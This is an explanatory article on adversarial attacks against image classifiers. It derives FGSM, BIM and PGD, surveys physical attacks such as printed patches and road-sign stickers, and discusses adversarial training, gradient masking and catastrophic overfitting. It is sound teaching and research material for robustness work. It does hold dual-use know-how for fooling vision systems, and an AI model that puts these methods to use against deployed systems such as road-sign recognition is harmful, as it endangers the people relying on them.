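# From FGSM, BIM, MIM and Carlini-Wagner to physical adversarial attacks

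## Adversarial examples and what changes when a camera is in between

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Images are the most studied case. A change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network label a dog as an aeroplane. Most methods for finding such a change use the network's gradients. Four of them appeared between 2014 and 2017 and became standard: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the momentum iterative method (MIM) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four assume the attacker can set every pixel of a digital image. Physical attacks drop that assumption. The attacker prints a picture, wears a pair of glasses or puts a sticker on a sign, and a camera produces the pixels that reach the network.

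### The quantities an attack works with

An image classifier takes pixel values and returns a class. Its last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and lorry become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the label is "cat". Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write Z(x) for the logits of an image x and F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities.

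Training needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.41 if the picture above shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a lorry. During training, backpropagation computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight in the network, and the optimiser adjusts the weights to reduce the loss while leaving the images unchanged.

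An attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. Backpropagation carries the derivative back to the pixels to give the input gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each pixel value increased slightly. In their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) call moving the pixels in the direction that raises the loss "undoing training".

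An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one wrong class in advance and lowers the loss for that class. The distinction matters most when there are many similar classes. On ImageNet, a photograph collection with 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) called uninteresting in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*.

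Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights, and so can compute the input gradient exactly. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights and sees at most the model's outputs, but can still exploit transferability, the tendency of an adversarial example made on one model to fool another. They use gradients from a surrogate model they can inspect to make the example, then present it to the target.

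### How large is a change?

Consider a grey image of four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). One attacker shifts the pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4. Another leaves three of them alone and brightens the fourth by 8. Three norms compare the two:

- The L0 norm counts altered pixels, which gives 4 for the first attacker and 1 for the second.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares. It comes to 8 for both.
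- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel: 4 for the first, 8 for the second.

The two changes are the same size under L2, but the second is smaller under L0 and the first is smaller under L-infinity. Carlini and Wagner, who built a version of their attack for each norm, concede that none of the norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

The perturbation budget, epsilon, is the largest change the attacker allows under the chosen norm. Papers state it on two scales, which often causes confusion. Kurakin and colleagues keep pixels as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and limit epsilon to 16 or less in most of their experiments, because viewers see changes of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all. Other researchers divide by 255, so pixels run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 16 becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. Much smaller budgets can be enough to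 fool a network. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows a network that recognises a robin with 98.23% confidence, then mislabels it after an attack that changes no pixel by more than 4/255, or about 0.016.

### The first attack, and its price

The term "adversarial example" goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). Given an image x and a wrong class t, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by L2, such that the classifier assigns t to x + r and every pixel of x + r stays between 0 and 1. The limit on pixel values is the "box" in the method's name, box-constrained L-BFGS. L-BFGS is a general optimisation routine that uses past gradients to estimate how the objective curves.

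Solving this exactly is too hard for a neural network, so they minimised a combined quantity:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, t), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The first term penalizes the size of the change. The second falls as the network's confidence in class t rises, and the constant c sets the balance between them. If c is too large, the image changes too little to flip the label, and if c is too small, the label flips but the change is larger than necessary. The method therefore solves the problem for different values of c, looking for the closest image that still gets the label t.

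It worked on every network they tried. They showed altered photographs that AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labelled "ostrich", with an average distortion over 64 examples of 0.0065 on the 0 to 1 scale. If that figure uses the same root-mean-square measure as their experiments on handwritten digits, it is less than two brightness levels out of 255. In the digit experiments, accuracy was still 51% after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about a sixteenth that size reduced it to zero.

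Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the digit data. Adversarial images made with the smallest possible change for the first network gave the second an error rate of only 5.9%, against 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size gave 2.7%. A change that only just crosses one network's boundary is fragile, and enlarging it makes it much more robust, which also matters when a camera captures the image.

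L-BFGS required a separate optimisation for each image, repeated for several values of c. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) wanted to train networks on large numbers of adversarial images and found L-BFGS too computationally demanding for extensive experiments. They replaced it with FGSM, which needs a single gradient computation per image.

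### From the file to the model

In all of these experiments the attacker fed pixels directly to the network. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had always assumed such access, and that an attacker does not have it when the target is a robot or surveillance system that sees through a camera. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) describes the digital route as "virtual-to-virtual" and the physical one as "virtual-to-real-to-virtual". On the physical route, a pattern loses information first when it is printed and again when the camera captures it.

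A printer can reproduce only part of the range of colours in a digital file. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) measured the shortfall for one printer by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. The median error was 14.4 on a standard scale where 1 is roughly the smallest colour difference a person can see. Average chroma, the strength of a colour, was about 46% lower than requested. In the road-sign attacks of *GRAPHITE* (2020), blue was harder to print than other colours. Printers also build shades out of small dots (dithering), and *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on scanned ballots, notes that the early print experiments did not account for this.

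A digital image is flat, but a car body curves and a shirt folds as its wearer moves. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) traces a shift in research from flat printed patches to textures optimised directly on a 3D model of the object. Even a flat decal needs a real surface to hold it. Shrestha and colleagues observe that a digital composite can spread a patch across a lorry's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, although the vehicle has no such continuous surface.

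The same print gives different pixel values at noon, at dusk and under a lamp, and these lighting changes are hard to simulate. *GRAPHITE* imitated them with gamma correction, which raises each colour channel to a power. This leaves zero and full intensity unchanged, so pure blue stayed pure blue in the simulation. Real sun glare did alter it, and the attack worked better indoors.

**Distance and angle.** A camera further away records the pattern with fewer pixels. In the aerial set-up of Shrestha and colleagues, a patch two metres wide has 256 texture elements across its width, and each image pixel covers 5.6 centimetres. The patch is therefore about 36 pixels wide in the image, and each pixel averages about seven elements across its width, so finer detail is lost. An oblique view also compresses the pattern. For a sign seen from a moving car, distance and angle change continuously. *Robust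 Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) identifies this as the most dynamic part of the problem.

**Lens, sensor and processor.** A perturbation of a few brightness levels may be too small for a camera's sensor to register, and noise can obscure it. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which three cameras photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds. On average, 78% of pixels differed between one shot and the next. That percentage overstates the variation because it counts even a difference of a single level. But the largest difference at any one pixel averaged about 75 levels, far above the budget of 16 in the digital experiments.

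A camera's image processor turns raw sensor readings into the finished picture by converting them into colours, sharpening edges and removing noise. Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, showed that this stage can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify it or create one. They computed changes to raw sensor data that fooled a classifier in 92% of cases when one chosen processor produced the image, and designed them to leave the same classifier's output intact when other processors did. An attack's success rate on one camera therefore may not hold on another.

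**Cropping and resizing.** A typical road-sign classifier receives a crop of the camera frame, resized to a fixed number of pixels. The new pixel grid generally does not line up with the grid on which the attacker computed the pattern, so resizing mixes neighbouring values again.

Biton and colleagues measured how much of their effect adversarial patches lose when they are printed and placed on real objects. They generated patches against two object detectors, models that locate and label objects in a scene, and tested them on five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign. Average detector confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with the patch pasted in digitally. It was 0.90 with the same patch printed on an industrial machine and stuck to the object, so most of the effect was lost. Both attacks used a software library's default settings, so better-prepared patches might lose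 less.

### Control over a scene instead of an image

A digital attacker can ignore nearly all of this, including ink, surface, light, viewpoint and lens. Resizing may matter if the attacker edits a file before the system prepares it for the network, but it is fixed arithmetic that the attacker can work out beforehand. A physical attacker needs a perturbation that still works after all of these steps, without knowing which distance, light or camera will apply.

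A physical attacker also controls much less of the image. The L-BFGS attack and FGSM change the whole picture, including the background. Someone who alters a stop sign can change only the sign's surface, and Eykholt and colleagues point out that the background also varies with the viewpoint. Other physical attacks leave the object unaltered. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a survey of a decade of physical attacks, also covers those that exploit the camera itself and those that change what lies between the camera and the object, for instance with light. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) lists shadows, reflections and neon beams as means of attack, and notes that they often depend on particular lighting.

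In exchange, the physical attacker can usually drop the small perturbation budget. Wiyatno and colleagues distinguish imperceptible changes, which people cannot see, from inconspicuous ones, which people may see but not find suspicious. A garish sticker on a lamppost may attract no attention, even though it would exceed any L-infinity limit used in the digital literature. Most physical attacks exceed these limits because they need a signal strong enough to reach the sensor.

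Physical attacks do not strictly need large perturbations. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports a set-up in which changes of only 4/255 reduced a model's accuracy to zero through a real camera. But the pattern's pixels must align exactly with those of the camera image, and even then the loss curves stay well short of those for the same kind of attack on a digital file.

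## One gradient step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues derived FGSM by assuming that the loss is nearly linear close to any given image. Under that assumption, one gradient is enough to find the change of a given size that increases the loss most.

### Deriving the step

Write J(x, y) for the loss on an image x with correct label y, and g for the input gradient at x, with one entry gᵢ for each of the n pixel values. When the attacker adds a small perturbation η, the straight-line approximation of the new loss is

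J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

The attacker wants this sum to be as large as possible while no ηᵢ exceeds ε in either direction. The L-infinity norm limits each pixel separately, so a large change to one pixel leaves the others' allowance untouched and the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. The term gᵢηᵢ can never exceed ε|gᵢ|. It reaches that value when ηᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one. The best perturbation is therefore ε times the sign of the gradient:

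x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Each pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the predicted rise in the loss, so the total is ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the gradient's L1 norm. If the step takes a pixel outside the valid range, the attacker clips it to the nearest valid value.

Suppose that in the grey image of four pixels the gradient is 0.05, −0.02, 0.01 and −0.08 per brightness level, and the budget is 4. FGSM shifts the pixels by +4, −4, +4 and −4, for a predicted gain of 4 × 0.16 = 0.64. It uses only the gradient's sign because the L-infinity norm limits each pixel separately, so the third pixel moves as far as the fourth, although its gradient is an eighth as large. An L2 norm limits all the shifts together, and the best step is then proportional to the gradient itself. A step of the same L2 length, 8, would shift the pixels by about 4.1, −1.7, 0.8 and −6.6 and gain 0.78, but the first and last shifts exceed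 the L-infinity limit of 4.

A targeted attacker instead steps downhill on the loss for the chosen class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often set t to the class with the lowest predicted probability for the image. Either version requires one forward and one backward pass through the network.

### Why many tiny changes add up

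The arithmetic is clearest for a linear score, which is the sum of each input multiplied by its weight. Its gradient with respect to the inputs is the list of weights. If there are n weights with an average absolute value of m, the sign step moves the score by ε × m × n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input shifts by an epsilon of 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score moves by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If the score is the gap between two logits, that multiplies the odds between the two classes by more than 30,000. Random noise that adds or subtracts 0.007 at each input has the same L-infinity size, but its contributions mostly cancel. Its typical effect grows with the square root of the number of inputs and is only about 0.03, roughly 1/388 of the effect of the aligned change.

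The size of the shift depends on the weights, whose values are assumed in this example. Weights often shrink as a layer gains inputs. If they were 1/√n, about 0.0026, the sign step would move the score by 2.7 instead of 10.5, but its advantage over random noise would still be a factor of 388.

Goodfellow and colleagues used an epsilon of 0.007 for the best-known picture in the field, a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, mislabels as a gibbon. This epsilon corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, after GoogLeNet converts the pixels to real numbers.

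### The results of 2014

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the method mostly on small images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it used an epsilon of 0.25, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 1. A shallow softmax classifier, which has a single layer of weights, misclassified 99.9% of the altered digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images at an epsilon of 0.1.

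A change of a quarter of the range from black to white is easily visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it by arguing that MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits. The MNIST results are therefore weak evidence about imperceptible changes. Kurakin and colleagues came closer to testing such changes two years later on ImageNet, where they found error rates of about 63% to 69% with limits of between 2 and 32 brightness levels on the change to each pixel.

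### Is linearity the explanation?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the near-linearity of deep networks, whereas researchers had previously suspected extreme non-linearity. Designers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, but this linearity also lets small changes to the input accumulate.

Some of the evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" is strong. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the FGSM step is exactly the worst change within the budget. It raised the error rate on images of 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%, so adversarial examples do not require a deep network. In a deep maxout network, moving one image along the FGSM direction changed the logits in a few long, straight segments, and the wrong label held over a wide range of epsilon. Radial basis function networks, which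 respond only near particular stored points and are far from linear, misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM images, but with an average confidence of 1.2%.

Linearity could also explain transferability, if different networks learn roughly the same linear function. When a maxout network and a shallow softmax classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and a radial basis network did so 54.3% of the time. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that linearity did not explain all of the shared mistakes.

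Repeated small steps work much better than one large step, which they wouldn't if the loss were truly linear. The gradient would then be the same everywhere, so every step would follow the same signs, and twenty small steps would end at the same point as one large one. Kurakin and colleagues tested both attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with the least likely class as target and a budget of 16 levels. The single step left the network with 29.5% accuracy, and the repeated attack left it with 0.7%. The single step even did slightly worse at 16 levels than at 4, where accuracy was 27.2%. On a curved surface, a long step can pass over a peak in the loss and land where the loss is lower.

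*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) makes this objection to the linear account. It also describes a geometric alternative that Tanay and Griffin proposed in 2016. In their account, the decision boundary tilts so that it runs close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary, and a small push in such a direction crosses it.

Ilyas and colleagues offered another account in 2019, which *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) calls influential. In their view, networks rely on "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well on ordinary images but that small perturbations can destroy. An attack then changes evidence that, judging by the training data, the network was right to use. This explains why the weights point in directions so sensitive to small perturbations, which linearity does not explain.

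In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples mainly to superposition, in which a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. The features overlap, so changing one disturbs others. In toy models, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. In ResNet18, a standard image classifier, they showed only that training for robustness affects superposition, so the causal claim is weaker for real networks. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* connects the two accounts. In a synthetic dataset where the experimenters chose which features were robust, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, leaving fewer features to represent.

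Most of this is compatible with a modest version of the 2014 claim. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) sensibly distinguishes between linearity, which makes gradient attacks possible, and the arrangement of features, which determines which directions are sensitive. Linearity explains why a single gradient step so often succeeds, but it fails as a complete theory of adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis write that the field has no consensus on the mechanism.

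### Training on FGSM images, and masked gradients

In adversarial training, a network learns from adversarial images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, recomputing the FGSM images as the weights changed. On MNIST, this reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size had almost no effect on this error, which was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

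In that experiment, the adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of FGSM images computed on the original, undefended network, slightly more than the 17.9% it misclassified when the images were computed on the trained network itself. The opposite would be expected, since an attacker with full knowledge of a model should do better than one working from a surrogate, and the result looks more important now than it did then.

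Kurakin and colleagues scaled adversarial training up to ImageNet, using the one-step attack towards the least likely class. At a budget of 16 levels, this training raised accuracy on one-step adversarial images from 29.5% to 73.9%, close to the 77.6% on clean images, but the trained network's accuracy against the repeated version of the same attack was 1.5%.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained what had happened. One-step training lowers the loss at a single point near each image, chosen using the gradient. The network can achieve this by becoming robust everywhere within the budget. But its weights also determine the gradient, so it can instead bend the loss surface close to the image until the gradient points to a harmless perturbation. The training loss is low in both cases, but in the second, called gradient masking, damaging images still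 exist within the budget and the gradient no longer leads to them.

Their measurements of the ImageNet network fit the second case:

- On a normal Inception v3, the one-step and multi-step perturbations had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 means the same direction. On the trained one it was 0.02.
- The trained network's gradients were larger on average than the normal network's (0.17 against 0.10), so the surface around the images had not simply gone flat.
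- One-step images computed on the trained network itself gave it an error rate of 26.6%. Images computed on Inception v4, an undefended network, gave it 36.3%.

Tramèr and colleagues also found a way around the masking that takes little computation. The attacker first takes a small random step to leave the sharply curved region around the image, then computes the gradient there.

Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a related effect, which they called label leaking. Networks trained on FGSM images generated with the true label became more accurate on such images than on clean ones. They believed the sign step is so simple and predictable that the network learns to recognise it and infer the label from the perturbation. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness.

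One-step training remains attractive because training on multi-step attacks takes far more computation, and research on it now centres on a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a budget of 8/255. Within one pass through the data, the network's accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, while it remained robust to FGSM. Pan saved checkpoints every 25 batches and found that the collapse took only 75 batches. During the collapse, accuracy on clean images rose and accuracy against a weak three-step attack rose to 86%, so anyone testing with that attack would have concluded that the network had improved.

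Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, show how contorted the surface becomes. They attacked a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different lengths. Its accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, a smaller step in the same direction. The network had learned to handle little beyond the step length used in training. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation, treating the perturbation as a trigger that the network has overfitted, much as in label leaking.

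Remedies exist, but each has limits. Teymourian and colleagues credit Wong and colleagues with discovering in 2020 that a random starting point can prevent the collapse. The Teymourian method varies the step length according to how curved the surface is. Pan resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops. In four runs on CIFAR-10, this gave 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, with no collapse. But the reset has to be combined with a more elaborate training method. It fails with plain FGSM training because the running average drifts too.

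### Does the sign throw away too much?

The sign function keeps the direction in which each pixel should move and discards how much that pixel matters. With two pixels, as *Adaptive Perturbation for Adversarial Attack* (2021) points out, only eight directions remain. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, measured the distortion as the angle θ between the gradient and its sign:

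cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√n · ‖g‖₂)

For a gradient of (0.5, 0.1), the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is 33.7 degrees. If the gradient's entries followed a normal distribution, the cosine would be about 0.8 and the angle about 37 degrees, however many pixels the image had. A gradient concentrated in a few pixels would give a larger angle.

Cheng and colleagues scale the gradient to the length of the sign step without changing its direction. They report that this raised the success of untargeted black-box attacks by up to 27.5%, and by roughly 10% on average.

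The derivation still holds. For a single step on a linear loss under an L-infinity limit, the sign of the gradient is optimal, and a stretched gradient loses part of its length when the attacker clips it back to the limit. The objection matters when the loss surface is curved, or when the attacker takes several steps, since the early ones need not respect the full limit at each pixel.

In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined why attacks that used raw gradients instead of their signs had usually done worse. In a seven-step attack on a robust CIFAR-10 network, the sign version pushed 86.9% of pixel changes to the edge of the budget. The raw version pushed only 59.1% to the edge and left many pixels near their starting values. The network's accuracy was 43.19% under the sign attack and 44.54% under the raw one. The raw attack was weaker partly because clipping after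 every step erases the size information that raw gradients were meant to keep. Yang and colleagues therefore let a stored copy of the perturbation exceed the budget and clipped only the version added to the network's input. This lowered accuracy to 42.88%, slightly below the sign attack. Across their other white-box tests the improvement was never much more than one percentage point, so an attacker who knows the model loses little by using the sign.

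Using the sign may be a bigger drawback when the attack has to transfer to other models. Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, note that a sign step is equivalent to an ordinary gradient step whose length, at each pixel, is divided by the size of the gradient there. As the attack nears a peak and the gradient shrinks, this length grows, whereas a careful search would shorten it. Their alternative only lets the length shrink. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, replace the sign with a scale that depends on accumulated past gradients. Both groups report better transfer than with sign-based attacks.

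In adversarial training, taking the sign of the gradient may contribute to the collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the sign step with one derived from a different norm and reports 49.62% accuracy against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The same recipe with the ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs, which is suggestive, but three runs are limited evidence.

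### Where FGSM is still in use

Multi-step methods have long been stronger than FGSM for attacking a known model. FGSM is still used where speed or simplicity matters more than strength, mainly in adversarial training, which runs the attack on every batch. Its images also transfer between models better than those from the plain multi-step attacks that Kurakin and colleagues tried. Researchers used FGSM to make some of the first printed adversarial photographs.

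FGSM is also a common first test in new applications. *Adversarial Robustness Analysis of Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses it alongside a multi-step attack. If FGSM fools a model, the model is vulnerable, but a model that resists it is not necessarily robust, because it may just have masked gradients.

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses FGSM to measure how much access to gradients helps an attacker. Against one quantum classifier, FGSM at an epsilon of 0.05 succeeded 24 times as often as random noise of the same size. At an epsilon of 0.5, it succeeded only about three times as often, because random noise that large also begins to push samples across the decision boundary. These ratios are rough because the test set had only 60 samples.

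Computing even one gradient is too slow for some purposes, so *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) skips the backward pass. It uses a linear formula to estimate the gradient from the network's internal activations during the forward pass, then takes the sign of the estimate.

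## Many small steps: the basic iterative method and PGD

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole perturbation. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and repeats. Kurakin and colleagues introduced BIM in 2016, in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, as a straightforward extension of FGSM.

### The algorithm

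For an image x with correct label y and pixel values from 0 to 255, BIM works as follows:

1. Start from the unaltered image, so x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image and move each pixel by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Clip the result. A pixel that is now more than ε from its original value goes back to that limit, and a pixel below 0 or above 255 goes back to the valid range.
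4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

As a formula:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

Clipping always compares the pixels with the original image, so the total change stays within the budget however many steps the attack takes.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 brightness level and the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε. They chose this rule heuristically, to let pixels reach the limit of ε while keeping the computation manageable. When ε is 8, the two values are 12 and 10, so the attack runs for 10 steps. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches the limit after 8 steps, and the two extra steps make up for one step in the wrong direction. Ten steps take ten forward and backward passes, compared with one for FGSM.

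The same paper describes a targeted version, the iterative least-likely-class method, which repeats FGSM's targeted step towards the class that the network considers least probable for the clean image:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y_LL)))

The target y_LL stays fixed, and α and the number of steps are the same as before. In a well-trained classifier, the least likely class usually has little in common with the true one, so a successful attack causes a serious mistake.

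### Why recomputing the gradient helps

Suppose an attacker can shift each pixel of a two-pixel image by up to 4 levels, and shifts of a and b change the loss by 3a + 1.5b − ab, on an arbitrary scale. The last term curves the loss surface, so brightening the second pixel raises the loss less as the first gets brighter.

At the original image the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 1.5 for the second. Both are positive, so FGSM shifts both pixels by +4. The straight-line approximation predicts a gain of 18, but the actual gain is only 2. BIM with an α of 1 takes five steps at this budget:

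| Step | Shifts (a, b) | Gradient at that point | Gain in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | +1, +1 | 2, 0.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | +2, +2 | 1, −0.5 | 5 |
| 3 | +3, +1 | 2, −1.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | +4, 0 | 3, −2.5 | 12 |
| 5 | +4, −1 | 4, −2.5 | 14.5 |

After two steps, the second pixel's gradient turns negative, so BIM reverses direction for that pixel. In the fifth step, clipping holds the first pixel at +4. Three more steps would bring the attack to the corner (+4, −4), where the gain is 22, the largest possible within the budget.

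### FGSM and BIM on 50,000 photographs

Kurakin and colleagues compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, attacking Inception v3 with budgets from 2 to 128 levels. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the network's top prediction is correct, and top-5 accuracy, the share for which the correct label is among its five most probable.

Even at the smallest budgets, FGSM halved top-1 accuracy and cut top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Top-1 accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 and fell slowly to almost zero at 128. BIM was more effective than FGSM at budgets below 48 but stopped improving after that. The least-likely-class method made the network misclassify most images even at small budgets.

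Their follow-up paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, gives exact top-1 accuracies for budgets up to 16. The network scored about 78% on clean images.

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step towards the least likely class | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

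Top-1 accuracy understates BIM's advantage over a single step, which looks small here. In a smaller test on 1,000 images at a budget of 16, FGSM gave Inception v3 a top-1 error rate of 65% and a top-5 error rate of 46%. For BIM the figures were 78% and 76%. FGSM often leaves the right label in second to fifth place, while BIM usually pushes it out of the top five.

BIM's plateau at about 26% is odd, because misclassification as the least likely class would have counted as a success for it too. The targeted version found images within the budget that fooled the network completely, so the 26% reflects a limit of BIM's search and overstates the network's robustness.

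A simpler explanation for FGSM's flat curve is that the method moves practically every pixel by the full epsilon, so raising the budget from 2 to 32 makes the noise sixteen times stronger without improving its direction. Accuracy eventually falls because the noise obscures the picture, and Kurakin and colleagues note that people can no longer recognise it either. At 128 levels an attacker could turn any photograph uniformly grey, and failing to classify a grey square does not reveal a particular weakness in the classifier.

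The iterative methods make finer changes than FGSM, and some pixels change by less than the limit. These finer patterns are a disadvantage outside the white-box setting, because BIM images transfer less well to other models than FGSM images and lose more of their effect when printed and photographed.

### From BIM to PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard method for optimising under a constraint, and BIM is a special case of it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the field's reference attack. The method is called "descent" even though the attacker maximises the loss, because this is the same as minimising its negative.

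PGD generalises BIM in two ways. The first is projection, which moves the image to the nearest point in the set of allowed images after each step, whatever shape that set has. For an L-infinity budget the set is a box, and projection is the same as clipping. For an L2 budget the set is a ball, and projection shortens the whole perturbation without changing its direction. If two pixels have shifted by 6 and 8 and the budget is 5, the L-infinity projection gives shifts of 5 and 5, and the L2 projection gives 3 and 4.

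The second change is that PGD usually starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the image itself. The attacker can run it several times and keep the result with the highest loss. In the two-pixel example, the corner (−4, +4) is a second peak, with a gain of only 10. An attack that starts near that corner gets stuck there, and the attacker has to restart from another point to reach the peak of 22. BIM always starts at the image, so running it again gives the same result.

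A real network could have many such peaks, and an attacker would never know whether a much higher one lay elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues examined this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the box, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better examples than PGD does. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot rule out an isolated, much higher peak that gradients do not lead to.

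### PGD inside the training loop

If PGD comes close to the worst case, then a network that withstands PGD should withstand other gradient attacks too. Mądry and colleagues expressed this as a single objective for the weights θ:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ ]

The attack solves the inner maximization, and training solves the outer minimization. The procedure is the adversarial training of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that it uses PGD instead of FGSM and trains the network only on the altered images.

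Training updates the weights as if the altered images were ordinary data, even though those images depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that a gradient descent step computed at the point of maximum loss also lowers the maximum itself. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because neural networks are not perfectly smooth and PGD finds the maximum only approximately. In the experiments, though, the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

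On CIFAR-10 they trained with seven steps of 2 levels and a budget of 8, and tested with up to 20 steps. The accuracies of three copies of the same wide network show how much the training attack matters:

| Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training fails here in the same way as one-step training did on ImageNet. BIM leveled off at 26% on ImageNet, but the first row also shows that an untargeted attack need not do so, although the data and the network differ.

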